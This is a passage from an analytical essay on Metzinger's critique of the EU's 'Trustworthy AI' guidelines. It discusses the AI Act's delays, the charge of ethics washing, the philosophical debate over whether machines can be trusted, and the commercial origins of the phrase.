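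The postponements were partly due to a shortage of technical standards. A company that follows the official standards can presume it complies with the Act, which makes them very useful for preparing. The Commission asked two European standards bodies to write them in May 2023, but the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard.

Both people who want less regulation and people who want more have criticized the postponements. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding. She says the changes are mostly cosmetic and that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". Metzinger had accused companies of buying time, but Raposo thinks the legislators did so.

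Metzinger's expectation of delay has partly come true. The AI Act's high-risk rules will start to apply more than eight years after his essay. But EU laws often take this long. The EU's data protection regulation took more than four years from proposal to adoption, while the AI Act took a little over three. The expert group's mandate ended in July 2020, so its debates can hardly explain why engineers missed deadlines for standards in 2025. If the debates held up the law at all, they did so before April 2021, when the Commission proposed it. It is impossible to know whether the Commission would have started drafting in 2018 if it had not asked for ethics guidelines first.

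Even if the ethics debate did delay legislation, that alone would not prove ethics washing. By Metzinger's definition, someone must have organised the debate in order to cause the delay. A company trying to delay regulation would have welcomed the 2019 pilot phase, but so would one that believed regulators should learn more before acting. Smuha, who had no business to protect, praised the pilot for the second reason.

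Some direct evidence of intent exists outside the expert group. Green cites a field study of ethics work in Silicon Valley in which researchers routinely heard people at industry events describe ethics as a way to stave off government regulation. Showing the same intent in the expert group would require internal documents or candid accounts from its industry members. The closest evidence so far is Metzinger's report of their ultimatum, but it concerns what they wanted removed from the Guidelines, not when they wanted a law.

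## Whether an AI system can be called trustworthy

In his essay, Metzinger says "trustworthy AI" is conceptual nonsense and "hence" a way of developing future markets. *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense ‘Trustworthy AI’* (Freiman, 2022) quotes him calling it "a marketing narrative invented by industry, a bedtime story for tomorrow's customers". Freiman, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, rightly separates the two claims, since people can adopt a confused phrase in good faith.

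### The argument from goodwill

Metzinger states the first claim in a few sentences and does not argue for it at length. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, want to rescue the phrase, but they first set out the argument against it:

1. Something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives or goodwill, or follows moral obligations towards the person who trusts it.
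2. AI systems have no motives, goodwill or moral obligations.
3. Therefore, AI systems cannot be trustworthy.

The conclusion is that asking whether an AI system is trustworthy or untrustworthy makes no sense, like asking what colour a number is. Philosophers call this a category mistake.

The first premise depends on a distinction between trust and reliance. People rely on something when they act on the assumption that it will do what they expect, as they do with seat belts and heating systems. Most philosophers think trust requires something more, an idea Freiman traces to three of them. Annette Baier wrote in 1986 that trust can be betrayed, while someone who merely relies on a thing can only be disappointed. Russell Hardin added that the trusted person has some discretion and might abuse it. Karen Jones concluded that trust is not an attitude people can take towards machinery. If a lift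 gets stuck, for example, the passengers may be annoyed with it, but they would feel betrayed only by a maintenance company that had signed off an inspection it never carried out.

Ordinary speech doesn't separate trust from reliance so strictly. Zanotti and colleagues note that people can sensibly say they trust their scales or rely on their cardiologist. "Trustworthy AI" is therefore nonsense only to someone who accepts the first premise, and some philosophers do not. They think that trusting something means judging how likely it is to perform well. On one such account, a doctor trusts a diagnostic system once she relies on it without monitoring it. Mark Ryan, who wrote one of the fullest versions of the objection in 2020, replies that this is reliance, not trust. Examples can't easily settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about which ones count as trust.

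Metzinger's wording is also too narrow. He says that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy, and in the next sentence he imagines an untrustworthy corporation or government. Neither is human, although both consist of people whom others can hold to account. The second premise is true of present systems but might not be true of future ones. Zanotti and colleagues leave future systems aside. Metzinger cannot do this as easily, because he wanted the Guidelines to discuss machines that might develop a morality of their own, and such a machine could be trustworthy or untrustworthy in the full sense.

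### The untrustworthy owner

Metzinger's example of an untrustworthy owner is more persuasive than the general argument. Suppose an interior ministry buys a facial recognition system to pick out protesters in a crowd. The system is accurate and hard to hack, so the officials can rely on it. This makes things worse for the protesters, since a less accurate system would have missed some of them.

The example shows that technical quality can make a bad owner more dangerous. It does not show that calling a machine trustworthy is a category mistake, because someone who thinks machines can be trustworthy could say that this one is not. The example also raises a problem for Ryan's proposal to replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI". The ministry's system is reliable, so the new name would be accurate, but the protesters would learn nothing about the ministry from it.

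The example does not refute the Guidelines either, because robustness is only one of their three conditions. The ministry's system would fail the ethical one, whatever national law allowed. In its December 2018 draft, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence had already extended trust beyond the technology itself to the way people build and use it, the laws and norms that govern it, and the way businesses and public bodies run AI services. The draft's glossary applies the ethical condition to the "development, deployment and use" of AI, all of which are human activities. The final Guidelines likewise cover all the people and processes around a system.

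Anyone who gives this answer largely concedes Metzinger's conceptual point. If a system counts as trustworthy only when the people who build, own and supervise it behave properly, then those people are the ones who do or do not deserve trust. But this does little damage to the group's position, since its definition still places requirements on the right people. The remaining objection is that the group chose a misleading name and that its members sometimes misled themselves with it, as when they wrote in the draft's summary that people will fully benefit from AI only "if they can trust the technology".

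The name also causes a practical problem when a product is sold to someone who uses it differently. A hospital might use a system to spot patients who need extra care, then sell it to an insurer that uses it to turn the same patients away. The software would be identical, but it would no longer be trustworthy AI under the Guidelines, and nobody could tell this from a label on the product. Rieder, Simon and Wong, three philosophers whom Freiman discusses, also criticize efforts to sell trustworthy AI as a ready-made label. They would extend trust only to the democratic and political culture around the products.

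### Whether the word does harm

Freiman thinks that if people ignore the objection and treat a machine as a moral agent, they may also hold it responsible, and the people who designed, used and audited it may then escape moral and legal scrutiny. The AI ethicist Joanna Bryson had argued in 2018 that nobody needs to trust AI as long as humans remain accountable. When a self-driving car has an accident, its manufacturer has to answer for it, and she sees no reason to treat other software differently.

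Freiman nevertheless expects the phrase to survive. Policymakers, engineers and investors already use it, and he thinks correcting them would waste ethicists' time. He would rather ethicists study why people distrust AI, because distrust can reveal who is gaining or losing power.

The risk he describes is plausible, but he gives no case in which the phrase let anyone escape responsibility. The AI Act is some evidence against it. Its first article names the uptake of "trustworthy" AI as a goal, yet the Act places its duties on the companies and authorities that supply or use the systems. The harm is more likely to occur in advertising, where a company can ask for trust while refusing the responsibility that should come with it. In Technology and Society's *AI vs "AI"*, Lewis, Marsh and Pitt complain that people who market AI as trustworthy also describe it as "beyond the control" of its creators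 once it leaves the shop floor.

Zanotti and colleagues defend the phrase "trustworthy AI" as useful. Their example is software that detects skin cancer. It can match or beat human specialists in tests, but some programs do much worse on dark skin. Often nobody can reconstruct how the software reached a diagnosis, and if the diagnosis is wrong, it is unclear who is responsible. "Reliable" describes how well the software performs, but people also need a word for fairness, transparency and human oversight.

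Zanotti and colleagues therefore propose two concepts of trust, one for people and one for AI. Both require more than reliability, and in both, trust gives some reassurance to a person exposed to risk. When a colleague holds a ladder for someone, the extra reassurance comes from her moral obligation not to let go on purpose. With AI, it comes from features such as fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy. A machine can have these without goodwill, so its lack of goodwill is no longer an objection to calling it trustworthy.

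This removes the contradiction, but almost any category mistake would disappear if one gave the word a second meaning. Zanotti and colleagues have to show why the same word should be used for both meanings. They argue that "reliance" cannot capture risk and vulnerability, yet one of their own examples of reliance is a seat belt in an accident. The ladder comparison also has a problem, since the colleague has the obligation herself, whereas an algorithm is fair because its developers made it so and someone keeps checking, which leads back to trusting people. They make a better argument in a footnote, where they mention that one could read "trustworthy AI" as a metaphor. The phrase would then be no more nonsensical than "a faithful copy".

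They also answer the worry about responsibility, but less well. They argue that if philosophers stretched "reliable" to include ethics, people might treat ethics as a design problem for engineers, which would also shrink human responsibility. This shows that "reliable" would have the same weakness as "trustworthy", but it does not remove the weakness.

Georg Starke, another defender of trust in machines, has since warned against relying on trust too much. In 2022 he and his colleagues argued that medical AI could be trustworthy if one understood "intention" in a weaker sense. In 2025 he and Marcello Ienca wrote about the use of AI in devices that both read from the brain and act on it. According to *AI, neurotechnology and society*, a summary from the Technical University of Munich, they caution that trust is no substitute for regulation and must rest on openness, scrutiny and shared responsibility.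 Only people and institutions can provide these. Starke may disagree with Metzinger about the word "trustworthy", but he does not want patients to trust the device instead of the institutions that are supposed to control it.

### Where the phrase came from

There is little evidence that industry invented the phrase "trustworthy AI". Freiman tried to trace its source but could not. He uses Google search data to link its first wave of popularity to the expert group's December 2018 draft. Companies and trade associations held about half the seats in the group, so one of them may have suggested the phrase, but nobody has shown this.

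The commercial purpose is much easier to establish, because the members stated it openly. In the draft, they wanted to "use ethics as inspiration to develop a unique brand of AI". They reasoned that people may not adopt AI if they do not find it worthy of trust, and that its economic and social benefits would then be lost. They expected an ethical approach to create trust, which would increase "uptake" and help Europe achieve "responsible competitiveness". The members also promised a way for companies to formally endorse the Guidelines, which those companies could then have advertised.

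Much of the narrative about trustworthy AI came from the European Commission. The draft Guidelines refer to two Commission papers of 2018 that promoted "ethical, secure and cutting-edge AI" made in Europe and called for investment to boost its uptake. Metzinger's title mocks this slogan. On the day his essay appeared, the Commission published its own paper on the Guidelines, *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Its title emphasizes getting people to trust AI, which is different from making AI worthy of their trust. The Commission was also responsible for the "large-scale investment strategy" that Metzinger says ethics was decorating. He lets the Commission off too lightly by blaming industry for the narrative.

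Stamboliev and Christiaens (2024), in *How empty is Trustworthy AI?*, give the Commission a larger role. They call "trustworthy AI" an "empty signifier", the political theorist Ernesto Laclau's term for a word whose meaning people leave open so that groups with different aims can unite behind it. "Sustainability", for example, can unite people who want cleaner technology with people who want to consume less. Stamboliev and Christiaens say that such words are not nonsense. In their reading, the Commission used "trustworthy AI" to bring lawyers, ethicists and industry into one regulatory project, with "lawful" for the lawyers, "ethical" for the ethicists and "robust" for industry. They argue that industry's demands then dominated.

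The two philosophers' account explains the vagueness of the Guidelines better than Metzinger's does, since 52 people with different interests could agree more easily on a vague phrase than on a precise one. Their division into three camps is too neat, though, as they partly admit. Consumer groups, for example, want safe and robust products as much as engineers do.

People outside industry also often described trust as something useful to have. Krüger and Wilson (2022), in *The problem with trust*, reviewed more than 100 publications and found a growing tendency to treat the public's trust as a resource to extract, because AI systems need data from large numbers of willing users. Their sample included 65 journal articles and 29 government papers, but only two reports from industry consultancies. They did not choose it to be representative, so it cannot show who started talking this way, but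 it suggests that academics and officials needed little prompting from companies.

Ethics can serve a commercial purpose and still be real. Carmakers advertise safety, and some cars really are safer than others. Krokowski and Hirsch-Kreinsen (2022) ask in the subtitle of *Vertrauenswürdige KI Made in Germany und Europe* whether trustworthy AI is a distinguishing feature or a sales trick. It could be a distinguishing feature that also helps sales, and it is a trick only if the products are no better than anyone else's. In 2019 customers had no good way to tell whether they were better, because the Guidelines were voluntary and companies filled in the checklist themselves.

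### Metzinger's later statements

A year after the essay, in their article on the White Paper, Metzinger and Coeckelbergh called the Commission's "sustained emphasis" on the ideal of trustworthiness "ethically laudable". They also repeated the objection that no machine can be trustworthy, and said that everyone in the global debate knew about it by then. But later in the article they used the term "trustworthy AI" themselves, writing that "Facebook AI is not Trustworthy AI". If the objection is right, this is true of every AI system and is no criticism of Facebook. They evidently meant it roughly as the Guidelines do, that the company's business model falls short of an ethical standard.

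The article also makes a commercial case for trustworthy AI. The two philosophers expected the whole world to want European climate technology if the Commission developed trustworthy AI together with the Green Deal, the EU's climate programme. This could give Europe its own "unique selling point". In his 2021 interview with Forschung & Lehre, Metzinger said that Europe had already lost to the United States and China in some areas of technology, but that ethically trustworthy products might put it ahead again. He called the basic European idea exactly right, but dismissed the ethical standards of large European companies as a marketing strategy and a decoration.

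Metzinger's view of the concept is consistent, since an ideal can be good even if its name is confused, but his view of the marketing is consistent only if he objects just to false advertising. The interview fits that reading, because he wants Europe to sell technology that deserves trust and accuses companies of selling the appearance of it. The essay fits less well, because he writes there that talk of trustworthy AI is "in reality" about developing future markets, as if this discredited it, yet by 2020 he was recommending the same thing. Coeckelbergh may have written some of the 2020 article, but Metzinger gave the interview alone.

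In the interview, Metzinger concedes industry's argument that strict ethical standards may drive researchers and investors to countries with lower ones. The selling point would help answer this argument, because strict standards could attract business if customers preferred trustworthy products. He offers no evidence that customers do prefer them, and other countries can also use the phrase "trustworthy AI". Freiman lists an American government initiative on trustworthy AI from 2021 and a Chinese white paper from October of that year, three months after the interview. Any advantage for Europe therefore has to come from its rules and how well it enforces them.
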